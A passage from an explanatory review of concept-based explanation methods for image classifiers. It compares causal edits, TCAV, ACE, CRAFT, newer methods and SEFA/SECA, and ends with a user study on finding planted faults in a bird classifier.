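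The concept whose wealth reaches 20 in the fewest rounds ranks highest. If the stake is always 0.2 and every round pays 0.5, wealth grows by 10% per round and reaches 20 after 32 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 152 rounds. In the paper's experiments, stronger dependence led to faster rejection, but there is no proof yet that these tests always behave this way.

Testing many concepts requires higher limits. To control the false discovery rate at α among m concepts, the first to pass has to reach m/α, the second m/(2α), the third m/(3α), and so on. For 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first three limits are 400, 200 and 133. The guarantee holds however the tests overlap, so this procedure suits a table with many AND and NOT columns better than Benjamini and Hochberg's does. However, with 3,932 columns the first would have to reach 78,640, which takes 119 rounds of 10% growth instead of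 the 32 needed for a single concept.

Redundant features would need to be removed from such a table first. For example, "long" and "long hair" each add hardly anything once the other is known, so the conditional test could find both unimportant, although their shared association is one of the strongest in the data.

The results on real photographs are modest. The researchers classified animals with eight models trained on pictures and text. For each of ten species, they tested 20 attributes, half of them common in the species and half absent, and took the ten that a method ranked highest as its answer. On average, the global test got 65% of the ten right and the conditional test 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure is also debatable because it counts absent attributes as wrong, and a classifier might well use the absence of stripes to tell a horse from a zebra.

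### What a conditional test leaves open

One of the paper's experiments shows that a feature can pass a conditional test without the classifier relying on it. The researchers trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial pictures. They made the number of red threes depend on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, so that a guess based on those two counts would be right 90% of the time. The network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have responded to the red threes themselves.

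The local test nevertheless found the green fives important to the predicted number of red threes in pictures with at least one orange three. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted only the red threes, which the paper presents as a weakness of heatmaps. But the heatmaps seem to be the better guide to what the classifier relies on. Pictures with more green fives tend to contain a different number of red threes, which is enough to produce the dependence. Painting out a green five would probably not change the predicted count of red threes.

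A conditional test never alters a picture. On a collection of bird photographs with human labels, the local test compared the scores of photographs that shared a set of features with the scores of those that shared the same set plus one more. This is stratification with better error control, and anyone could run it on a SEFA table. It finds features that carry extra information about the prediction, which narrows down the features the classifier might be using. But it holds constant only the features that were annotated.

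### Changing the feature and nothing else

The direct test of reliance is to change the feature. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f(I) as

CaCE = E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ].

E is the average over pictures I, and "do" means setting the concept to that value while leaving everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula compares pictures that happen to have the concept with pictures that don't. In the pedestrian example, the average score for "male" is 0.14 with long hair and 0.69 without it, a difference of −0.55, although the causal effect is 0.

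Goyal and colleagues measured both quantities in pictures they could edit exactly. In one set, each picture showed a red or green bar, and the classifier was trained to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical. In the other, they pasted the same cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They varied how often the colour or object appeared in each class and trained a new classifier each time.

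| Feature and classes | Share of each class with the feature | True effect | Plain association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, in horizontal and vertical bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Red, in horizontal and vertical bars | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Red, in horizontal and vertical bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Object, in bathrooms and showers | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Object, in bathrooms and showers | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 |
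| Object, in bathrooms and showers | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The association is larger than the true effect in every row. In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, and the association comes entirely from the uneven colours of the bars. For a classifier that is always right, those colours would produce a V of 0.2, the cut-off in the Delft studies.

In this table, strong associations go with real effects, presumably because a network is more likely to learn a shortcut that nearly always works. But a strong association doesn't guarantee an effect. Goyal and colleagues describe another classifier trained on bars, where 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. With enough training data, it learned to ignore colour. If all its predictions were right, red would have a V of 0.8 and an effect of zero, so no reasonable cut-off for V could have excluded red.

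Whether a network uses a feature also depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart. Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the pasted object. Ambulances and moving vans may also be easy to tell apart, so the classifier may not have learned to use a colour that is common on ambulances.

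For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues made the change by training a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it with the chosen concept switched on or off. One classifier had learned from photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When the autoencoder removed the glasses from a picture, this classifier's probability for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40. For a classifier trained on a 60:40 split, removing the glasses from another picture lowered the probability from 0.94 to 0.92.

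The software's accuracy depended on how it made the pictures. Where the true effect of the red bars was 0.39, creating pairs of pictures from scratch gave an estimate of 0.44, while rebuilding existing pictures gave 0.04. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks that don't require knowing the true effect. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless marker added at random should have almost none. In their test on coloured digits, the marker's effect was 0.003. Failing either check is a good reason to discard an estimate, though an estimate that passes both could still be wrong.

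### Matched faces

Hair length has been tested more thoroughly than most features. Balakrishnan and colleagues studied which features cause mistakes in two classifiers that label faces as male or female. Earlier research on photographs of members of parliament had found the highest error rates for women with dark skin, and the two classifiers showed the same pattern on those photographs. But hair length varied with skin colour in the photographs, and almost none of the women with light skin had short hair.

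To separate the two, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. A face generator represents each face as a point in a space with many dimensions, and moving the point in a certain direction lengthens the hair. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers reduced this effect by choosing directions for the features that were at right angles to each other.

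To check whether the edits had worked, the researchers had online workers rate each picture for gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked, with five people rating each feature. The researchers then discarded unrealistic or ambiguous faces, left out children and teenagers, and fitted a regression to the remaining 5,335 pictures, using the workers' ratings instead of the intended edits. They collected about 520,000 ratings in all, including those used to find the directions, in about ten hours. At 1.2 cents each, the ratings cost roughly 6,200 dollars.

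On the matched faces, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup all affected them, and the classifiers made more mistakes on women with shorter hair. The results on the photographs suggest collecting more pictures of women with dark skin, but the results on the matched faces suggest collecting pictures of women with short hair and men with long hair, whatever their skin colour.

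This gives some support to the Delft result for pedestrians, since it shows that other networks trained to label gender respond to hair length. But those networks processed clear portraits, while Soilis's processed small pictures from street cameras, in which changing the hair length may affect only a few dozen pixels.

The experiment also shows that an edit can change more than the intended feature. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, perhaps because long-haired men in the generator's training photographs tended to have one. Longer hair didn't lead to more mistakes on men, probably because the beard offset the hair's push towards "female", Balakrishnan and colleagues think. The regression could adjust for facial hair because workers had rated it, but they hadn't rated earrings, which the generator tended to add when it made a face with dark skin look female. A classifier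 might use the earrings, and correcting for that would require labelling them.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applies the same approach to systems that judge whether two pictures show the same person. An invented face has no true identity, so human annotators had to make this judgment too. The study collected 555,000 annotations for 48,000 pairs of pictures.

### Letting software choose the edit

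Software can search for a small change to an image that alters the prediction, without anyone naming a feature to change. The result, called a counterfactual, looks much like the original but gets a different label. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* does this for images of the retina. It uses the gradients of a disease classifier to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. To turn a healthy retina into a diseased one, the method adds lesions but keeps the blood vessels and the optic disc, so the image still appears to come from the same patient. Experts considered the results realistic.

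Counterfactuals could replace heatmaps in a method like SEFA. Annotators would see the original and altered pictures side by side and write down what had changed, such as "more small red spots". Every difference they named would come from a pair in which the prediction changed, which is better evidence than a bright patch on a heatmap. However, a realistic altered picture can easily contain several changes, and someone would still have to work out which of them affected the prediction.

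DiffEx, which Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, introduced, starts from names. A vision-language model looks at sample pictures and writes a list of features arranged from broad to specific, for example "beard" and then "goatee". An image editor adds each feature to N pictures, and the feature's score is the classifier's average output for the edited pictures:

score(s) = (1/N) Σ C(x′ᵢ),

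where x′ᵢ is a picture with feature s added and C is the classifier's score for the class in question. To save time, the software keeps only the broad features with the best scores and then tries their subtypes. This can miss a specific feature that matters if its broad group seems unimportant, much as SECA's search can miss a pair whose parts score nothing alone.

StylEx, an earlier method that Kazimi and colleagues compare with theirs, measures a feature's influence by how far the score moves in either direction:

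I(s) = (1/N) Σ | C(x′ᵢ) − C(xᵢ) |,

where xᵢ is the picture before the edit. The absolute value has one advantage over a plain average. Recall the invented vehicle classifier that answers "ambulance" when a vehicle has both a stripe and a light, or neither. Adding a light to a vehicle without one turns half of them into ambulances and the other half into vans. If all four cases are equally common, the causal concept effect is zero, although the classifier depends on the light every time. The mean absolute change is as large as it can be.

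The disadvantage is that absolute changes never cancel out. Almost any edit disturbs the picture a little and moves the score up or down, so even a feature that the classifier doesn't use will get an influence above zero. Both formulas also count side effects of the edit. For example, adding a beard may make the whole face look older, because the editor was trained on photographs in which mostly adult men have beards. An age classifier would respond to the older-looking face, and the change in its score would be attributed to the beard.

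### Rebuilding a class from fragments

Removing a feature tests whether the prediction needs it. Another test is whether a few features alone are enough to produce a prediction. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, tested this on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with ResNet50. For each class, they broke down the network's internal activity into four recurring patterns and found a small crop from a photograph to represent each one. They then stacked the four crops into a new picture and checked what label ResNet50 gave it.

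They excluded crops that the network already assigned to the class. For "basketball", the network labelled the four crops "jack-o'-lantern", "volleyball", "volleyball" and "horizontal bar", but it labelled the stacked picture "basketball" with a confidence of 0.96. The stacked picture received the intended label for 911 of the 1,000 classes, whereas random labels would be right for about one.

This is less surprising given that ResNet50 averages its final activity over the whole picture before it computes the scores. The scores for a stack should therefore be close to the average of the scores for its crops. For example, suppose each of four crops scores 8 for "basketball", 9 for its own top label, and 2 for everything else. "Basketball" still averages 8, while "volleyball", the top label for two of the crops, averages 5.5. A class can therefore have the highest score for the stack even if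 it came second in every crop. The test shows that the fragments contribute to the class, but the software chose them because they matched patterns that supported it.

The result is most useful when the fragments make no sense as an explanation. Stacking two of the basketball crops, one of a numbered jersey and one of feet on the floor of a sports hall, was enough for a confidence of 0.87. Herdt and Otero Baguer rightly call this a bias, since neither crop should count as a basketball. People still have to put the fragments into words, and it is as uncertain as with a heatmap whether the network responds to the jersey's number, fabric or colour.

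### Checking the edit itself

Any edit to a picture can change a classifier's output, so a fair test needs a control edit of similar size that doesn't involve the feature. In a comparison of two similar dog breeds, Herdt and Otero Baguer added a patch of grass to pictures and, separately, a black patch in the same place. The score for "Siberian husky" fell from 0.165 to 0.117 with the grass and to 0.143 with the black patch, so nearly half of the drop may have come from covering part of the picture. The score for "Alaskan malamute" rose from 0.080 to 0.100 with the grass but fell to 0.071 with the black patch, so the rise seems to come from the grass.

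Some features can't change without changing others. Lengthening a person's hair past the ears covers at least part of the ears, and a person seen from behind has to turn round to show a face. Goyal and colleagues assume in their definition that each concept can change independently, and they note that this fails when concepts exclude one another. An experimenter can still measure the combined effect of longer hair and of hiding what it covers, which is meaningful as long as nobody reads it as the effect of hair length alone.

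Comparing edits can also help to choose a name for a feature. To find out what "vehicle_under" refers to, someone could lighten the shadow on the road in one copy of each picture and the chassis in another. If only lightening the shadow changed the predictions, "shadow" would be the better name.

A developer with a finished SEFA table could test its top ten features this way without editing all 300 pictures. If the developer edited 30 pictures per feature and an edit never changed the label, they could be 95% confident that it would change the label in fewer than one in ten similar pictures. The developer should compare the scores as well as the labels, because when a label's score is very high, removing a feature the classifier uses may lower the score without changing the label.

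## Comparison with other concept-based methods

Editing photographs takes work, and an edit often changes more than the experimenter intended. Many methods avoid editing by using the network's activations, which are the numbers produced by each layer, or stage of processing. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that match something a person would recognise, then calculate how the class score depends on those patterns. The only internal information SEFA and SECA use is the gradients behind the heatmap. The Delft researchers compared them directly with only one activation-based method, ACE, and the results are easy to misread without knowing what ACE measures.

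### Testing a chosen concept with TCAV

ACE builds on TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures whether a class score is sensitive to a concept that the user chooses. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test "striped" on a classifier that recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. The software records the network's activations for both sets at one chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the resulting boundary and points towards the striped pictures. In some experiments, as few as 30 pictures of a concept were enough.

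For each zebra picture x, the software then computes

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v,

where a stands for the picture's activations at that layer and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. Suppose the layer had only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1), and v were (0.6, 0.8). S would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures.

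The TCAV score does not measure how much a concept would raise the class score. If the class score is just a weighted sum of the chosen layer's activations, its gradient is the same for every image, so each run gives a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, however weak the effect. A TCAV score of 1.0 therefore shows a consistent effect that may be very small.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With 500 runs, this is a lenient test of importance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs, the standard error of the average is only 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 would pass easily. The test removes unstable vectors, such as some for "dotted" in the zebra experiment,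 but it can't show that a concept matters much.

To check whether a stable vector represents the intended concept or something that accompanies it, Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other pictures by their similarity to the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, which suggests that the vector encoded suits and ties.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment with captions. Kim and colleagues printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out which cue each one had learned. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one trained with only correct captions, and the TCAV scores matched this result. An association test on the correctly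 captioned training pictures would have ranked the word "cab" near the top, because it appeared on every picture of a cab.

Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from the same experiment and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the two kinds of heatmap was SmoothGrad, which SEFA's annotators also describe. Annotators have an easier task because they only name what the map highlights, but a misleading map will still make the feature table misleading.

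TCAV's repeated training takes computing time. *FastCAV* (2025) presents a faster way to calculate the vectors and reports similar explanations when this method replaces the usual one in TCAV and ACE. Users still have to collect pictures of each concept, which Soilis found could take up to an hour.

### Finding concepts automatically with ACE

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) designed ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which they present in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, to find the concepts without a user's help. It takes about 50 pictures of one class and works as follows:

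1. Software cuts each picture into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces include whole objects, parts and textures.
2. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with grey and records the activations at one layer.
3. K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups with similar activations. The software keeps the 40 segments closest to each group's centre and drops groups that are small or come from only a few pictures.
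4. It uses each remaining group as the example pictures for a TCAV test.

The result is a list of patch groups, each with a TCAV score. The scores show which recurring parts of a class's images raise the classifier's output for that class, but the groups have no names.

ACE discards most of the image segments it extracts. Fifty images with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, but 25 groups of 40 hold at most 1,000 of them, or 14%. A rare but decisive cue would probably be discarded. SEFA has a similar weakness because V is low for rare features, but its feature table still records them.

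Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE's groups on 30 people. Participants correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for these groups and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less when describing a group in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". A group can therefore look coherent and still leave a reader unsure what it represents.

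When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring concepts from pictures that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of those pictures. They also found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 showed a jersey.

ACE sometimes returns the same thing as several concepts. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea separately, all with similarly high scores. These duplicates do less harm than duplicate names in a feature table because they don't lower the scores.

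### CRAFT and its successors

The grey filling is a weak point of ACE, because the network also responds to the grey area and to the outline of the segment. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that this can bias the results. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) avoids the filling by using rectangular crops. It also starts from pictures that the network assigned to the class, so it can include the network's mistakes, an advantage it shares with SEFA.

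CRAFT replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. The activations of n crops form a table A with one row per crop and p columns. The software looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and satisfy

A ≈ U Wᵀ

as closely as possible. W describes r concepts as patterns of activations, and U records how much of each concept every crop contains. A crop of a man with a chainsaw might contain a lot of "saw blade", some "jeans" and no "tree trunk". In ACE, by contrast, each segment belongs to a single group. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT can take the crops that contain most of it and repeat the procedure at an earlier layer to split it into simpler parts.

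To measure importance, the software multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all the other multipliers) ] / Var(Y),

where Y is the class score. It is the share of the score's variation that would remain if all the other concepts stayed fixed. For example, if the score were 3 times the first multiplier plus the second multiplier, the indices would be 9/10 and 1/10. Unlike a TCAV score, the index takes account of the size of the effect, and it includes effects that depend on two concepts together. But like Cramér's V it has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the concept counts for or against the class.

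CRAFT intervenes on the network by changing its activations, not the pictures. The resulting activations may be ones that no photograph would produce. CRAFT can also draw a heatmap for each concept. When a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", the heatmaps highlighted patches that resembled dirt and ski pants.

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers on new pictures. These are the average shares of correct predictions over three sessions:

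| Task | No explanation | SmoothGrad | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 62% | 74% | 71% | 94% |
| Leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart | 75% | 85% | 79% | 86% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 47% | 52% |

CRAFT helped greatly with the biased classifier but hardly more than SmoothGrad with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. Nobody has tested SEFA tables this way. The test would be useful because it doesn't require knowing what the classifier uses.

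Later methods have concentrated on making the patches easier to understand. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, cut pictures up with Segment Anything, the model that VCR also uses. They replace the grey filling with a technique that makes the network largely ignore everything outside the segment. Their method, HU-MCD, then splits the network's last activations, φ, into one part for each concept and a remainder. A class score is a weighted sum of these activations, so it splits in the same way:

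w · φ = Σ w · φᵢ + w · φ(rest)

Here w holds the weights for the class, and φᵢ is the part that belongs to concept i. The remainder is the part of the score that the concepts do not explain, which neither ACE nor a SEFA ranking can show.

In one study, 41 participants saw a highlighted region and picked the matching concept from five candidates of the same class. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD and 43% with ACE. They found 67% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% of ACE's.

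*Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) presents ABC, a method that crops three to eight patches per picture around the areas where the network is most active and factorises their activations as CRAFT does. ABC also picks the number of concepts automatically, discards incoherent ones and can merge those that are nearly the same. When 216 people matched an example to one of three groups of patches, they scored 95% with ABC and 69% with CRAFT.

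Part of that gap probably comes from the pruning. CRAFT's default of ten concepts per class often includes near-duplicates, and a question with two nearly identical answers is hard regardless of what the network has learned. In a second experiment, Bianchi and colleagues blanked out the concepts in the pictures one after another and measured how much the class score fell. The two methods gave similar curves, except that ABC's top concept caused a bigger drop. ABC's patches therefore seem much easier to understand, but they explain the network only slightly better, if at all, and people still have to put them into words.

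### Named neurons and concept bottlenecks

NetDissect, from 2017, gives names to single units of a network. It needs a collection of pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts and materials. For each unit, the software marks the pixels where the unit is most active and compares them with the outlines:

overlap score = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

If a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the score for "dog" is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The unit is named after the concept with the highest score. The score shows what a unit responds to, but not whether any class depends on it. The names also depend on the labelled collection, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found. A network may also represent a concept by a combination of units rather than a single one, which is why TCAV looks for a direction across all of them.

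A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each named concept on a fixed list, then predicts the label from those scores alone. If the ambulance score were 2 · (light) + 1.5 · (cross), lowering the light score from 0.9 to 0 would lower the ambulance score by exactly 1.8. No other method described here lets us calculate a named concept's effect so precisely.

However, the precise answer is about the concept's score, not the object in the picture. The part of the model that predicts "light" might respond to a white roof. Many concepts are also harder for a network to learn than the class itself, and the model must be trained this way from the start. Grobrügge and colleagues note that the standard version needs concept labels for the training pictures, though other self-explaining models learn their concepts without them. A SEFA table would make poor training labels, because a 0 can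 mean the feature was visible but outside the bright area.

### SEFA and SECA against ACE

Soilis compared SEFA with ACE on all three tasks. For SEFA, a trained annotator described 300 pictures per task. ACE received 300 pictures of each class for the vehicles and fish, and all the test pictures for the pedestrians. Soilis used 25 clusters, the same three segment sizes as Ghorbani and colleagues, and 20 repetitions of the TCAV test. He listed the five highest-scoring features or patch groups for each class. These are some of them, with ACE's patches in his words:

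| Predicted or tested class | SEFA, with V | ACE, with TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Female | long hair 0.58 | grey pavement 1.0; brown hair or brown background 0.97 |
| Male | short hair 0.52 | grey 1.0; white or grey shirt 1.0 |
| Ambulance | stripe 0.49 | black bumper 1.0; orange or red 1.0 |
| Moving van | vehicle_under 0.30 | black vehicle_under 0.69; orange or red letters 0.01 |
| Lobster | lobster claw 0.90; orange 0.82 | orange lobster body 1.0; white dish 0.86 |
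| Shark | shark body 0.78 | grey-blue water or shark body 1.0 |
| Tench | tench body 0.84 | beige fingers or green-yellow tench body 0.91 |

The methods agree best on the fish, where both found the lobster's orange body and claws and the bodies of the other two fish. They also agree on the vehicles more than the feature names suggest. SEFA found the stripe, which is often orange, and ACE found "orange or red". The low score of 0.01 is consistent with this, because it means a step towards orange or red letters would lower the van score in nearly every van picture. Both methods also linked the vehicle's dark underside to vans.

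SEFA and ACE produce almost entirely different features for the pedestrian images. SEFA's top features all concern hair length, while ACE's are mostly grey and white surfaces. ACE also tended to return colours when Balayn and colleagues ran it on the classifiers with a stronger bias. For the fish classifier with extra training, ACE returned only "white or light grey" and "white or beige", while SECA listed water, grass, trees and plates. For pedestrians chosen by the direction they faced, ACE did find "dark grey hair or shirt" for women and "light brown skin" for men, which may reflect the difference between the back and front of a head.

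The two Delft texts explain the colours differently. Soilis suggests that the pedestrian network, which has only two classes to separate, has many weights at zero and so gives ACE little information to use. Balayn and colleagues attribute the colours to the clustering, which they think groups segments by colour more easily than by object. The grey filling may also contribute, though neither study tried another filling colour.

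Another likely cause is how Soilis named the groups of patches. He looked at ten patches per group and named an element if it appeared in at least three of them. When every patch showed a different element, he named only the colour. One ambulance group contained bumpers, tyres and vehicle sides, so he called it "black". The network might have grouped those patches because of a texture or a hard edge, but under this rule he would still have named a colour.

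### Combinations and absences

Balayn and colleagues say SECA's main advantage is that it can test combinations of features, because an ACE group represents only one concept. A feature table can show that a stripe together with the vehicle's side is associated with "ambulance", while the side and underside together are associated with "moving van". To test a pair with TCAV, the user would have to collect pictures that show both features clearly.

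This flexibility adds little in the vehicle examples. In Soilis's table, a stripe scores 0.49 alone and 0.40 when combined with the side, while the underside scores 0.30 alone and 0.27 when combined with the side. The city stamps described earlier are a much better example, because only a combination of features could separate those classes.

One of the examples involving an absent feature is probably wrong. Balayn and colleagues link pictures with neither a stripe nor a flashing light to vans, with a V of 0.47, which is plausible. They also link "stripe AND NOT light" to vans, with a V of 0.44, although they link "stripe" by itself to ambulances, with a V of 0.5. Together, the two combinations cover every picture without a highlighted light. If both were linked to vans and the two labels were about equally common, "light" by itself would have a V of roughly 0.7 or more, but the highest V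 they list for this classifier is 0.5, for "stripe". More likely, the striped vehicles without a highlighted light were mostly ambulances, and someone misread the label because V has no sign to show which label a feature is linked to.

### Why grey scores 1.0 and 0.08

Grey shows most clearly how the two kinds of score differ. For the male class, ACE gave it a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible. In the feature table its V was only 0.08, because annotators had named it almost as often for the female label (59%) as for the male one (68%). (Soilis prints 80% for the men, but that would give a V of about 0.23, so the 68% in the conference paper must be the right figure.)

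Both scores can be correct. Take an invented classifier with these two class scores:

S(male) = 3 · (short hair) + 0.1 · (grey)

S(female) = 3 · (long hair) + 0.1 · (grey)

Grey has a TCAV score of 1.0 for both the male and female classes, because a step towards grey raises both scores in every picture. It raises them by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the difference between them, so grey does not affect the label, which depends entirely on hair. If grey is equally common among people with short and long hair, its V will be close to zero.

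TCAV, as Kim and colleagues define it, measures what raises one class score, whereas V measures what distinguishes pictures given one label from those given another. Soilis's results resemble the invented case, since "grey pavement" scored 1.0 for the female class and 0.75 for the male class. "Grey background" scored 0.99 for the female class, although annotators named it less often in pictures labelled female (22%) than in those labelled male (30%). That difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that grey backgrounds are associated with the female label.

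V can also be high when the TCAV score is low. The invented classifier in the previous section labelled people only by whether their face was visible, yet long hair had a V of 0.52. A TCAV test with a vector that represented only hair would show no effect. A disagreement between the two scores therefore doesn't refute either one.

Soilis's related explanation is that ACE shows what distinguishes ambulances among the network's 1,000 classes, while SEFA only shows what distinguishes them from vans. This accounts for "black", which had a TCAV score of 1.0 for ambulances and appeared in 83% of the ambulance pictures and 75% of the van pictures. It can't explain "grey", because the pedestrian classifier has only two classes.

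He also proposes that SEFA could imitate ACE by sorting features by how often they appear under one label. Such a list would put grey near the top because of its frequency rather than its effect on the score. A feature can be common in the bright areas without raising the score, and even rare features can raise it.

### How fair the comparison was

The people who named ACE's patches had designed the method they were comparing it with. They also changed the naming rule between the two studies. Soilis required an element to appear in three of ten patches, while Balayn and colleagues required a recognisable concept in at least five. A fairer test would have used outsiders who didn't know which method had produced the patches. But the namers' bias doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since participants in the HU-MCD study recognised fewer than half of ACE's concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues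 reported that incoherent concepts never reached the top five in their 100 classes, but they used the original ImageNet network, not one retrained on small street photographs.

The shark results are also weak because all eight of ACE's shark concepts had a p-value of 0.066, above the limit of 0.05, despite TCAV scores of 1.0. Soilis acknowledges this but reports them anyway. The same concepts also seem to be in the conference paper's table, although Balayn and colleagues write that they kept only sets with a p-value below 0.05. Scores that are always 1.0 would easily pass a test against 0.5, so the software presumably compared them with scores for random pictures. If so, random pictures must often have scored high too.

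Neither study reports results for TCAV itself. Soilis tried it on long and short hair but objected to the time it took to gather pictures and to the influence of the person choosing them. Balayn and colleagues left it out because it needs a concept to start from. That is reasonable for exploration, but they also recommend SECA for validation, where the user already has a concept. TCAV has a relative version that compares pictures of one concept with pictures of another. Running it on long and short hair would have tested SEFA's main pedestrian result directly, without relying on heatmaps or annotators.

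Above all, as Soilis says, nobody knows which features the ordinary classifiers use, so results on them cannot show which method is more accurate. Balayn and colleagues write that SECA gives a more complete set of correct concepts, but they could judge correctness on these tasks only by whether a concept seemed sensible. A classifier may have learned to use grey pavement as a sign of gender, even though hair is a more sensible one. The date stamps would have allowed a better comparison, because the jump in accuracy shows that the classifiers used them, but neither text reports what ACE found in that test.

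The choice between the methods depends partly on what a user has available and wants to know:

| Method | Access to the model | Example images | Human labour | Named output | Combinations | Causal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEFA, SECA | Gradients for the heatmap | About 300 for two or three classes | Three to five hours for a trained annotator | Yes | Yes, from existing columns | None for the named feature; the heatmap shows sensitivity to pixels |
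| TCAV | Activations and gradients | A set for every concept | Up to an hour per concept | Yes, chosen in advance | Only with pictures that show both | Direction of the effect of a small change in activations |
| ACE | Activations and gradients | About 50 per class | Naming the patches | No | No | Same as TCAV |
| CRAFT | Activations, and running altered ones through the network | Pictures given the label | Naming the patches | No | Counted in a concept's importance, but not listed | Effect of changing a concept's amount in the activations |
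| HU-MCD | Activations and final weights | 400 per class in the experiments | Naming the patches | No | No | Each concept's share of the class score |
| ABC | Activations and gradients | 500 per class in the experiments | Naming the patches | No | No | Estimated contribution to the class score |
| NetDissect | Activations of each unit | A collection with outlined concepts | Outlining, once per collection | Yes | No | None, unless someone switches the unit off |
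| Concept bottleneck | Control over design and training | Training pictures with concept labels | Labelling the training pictures | Yes | Depends on how the model computes the label | Exact effect of a concept's score, but not of the object in the picture |

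## Use by practitioners to find and correct faults

SECA's developers intended it for people who must decide whether a classifier is fit for use. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built SECA's results into an interface and watched 18 machine-learning practitioners use it for an hour each. Six had built an image classifier once or never, five had less than four years' experience with images, and seven had more.

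### A bird classifier with planted faults

Participants had to imagine taking over a classifier for ten bird species from an intern who had left. They had to decide whether it was ready for use and, if not, what to improve.

The researchers had planted faults through their choice of training pictures. Every gila woodpecker in the training set appeared with a cactus and no other bird did, but some test pictures showed gila woodpeckers without one. The training pictures of pine grosbeaks showed more red males than yellow females, so the classifier often mistook the females for American goldfinches. For hooded mergansers, both the training and test pictures showed water, so the classifier could rely on it and still be right.

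The interface showed a SmoothGrad heatmap for each picture, with the words crowd workers had used for the bright areas. It also had a ranked list of features, a table of which species the classifier confused with which, and a page on the features an expert would consider relevant or irrelevant for each species. Participants could look up any feature or combination of features on a query page.

Participants earned one point for identifying a fault and a suitable correction, or half a point for the fault alone. The average score was 3.5 and the highest was 7. By the researchers' count, two-thirds of the participants identified faults. Their corrections were often specific. Five participants suggested adding classes, for example by separating male and female grosbeaks.

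It is hard to tell how much the feature table contributed to this, because no comparison group worked without it. The researchers also raised four specific failures with every participant after free exploration, and the expert page gave strong hints about what was irrelevant. Their plots omit three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults, because the researchers judged that these people approached the task in a way that didn't suit the interface.

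### How people used the interface, and where they went wrong

All participants browsed the explanations, but only half ran queries. Most began with two species that the classifier confused and compared their pictures and heatmaps. Some formed an idea from the heatmaps and checked it against the feature list, while others started with the feature list and then turned to the heatmaps.

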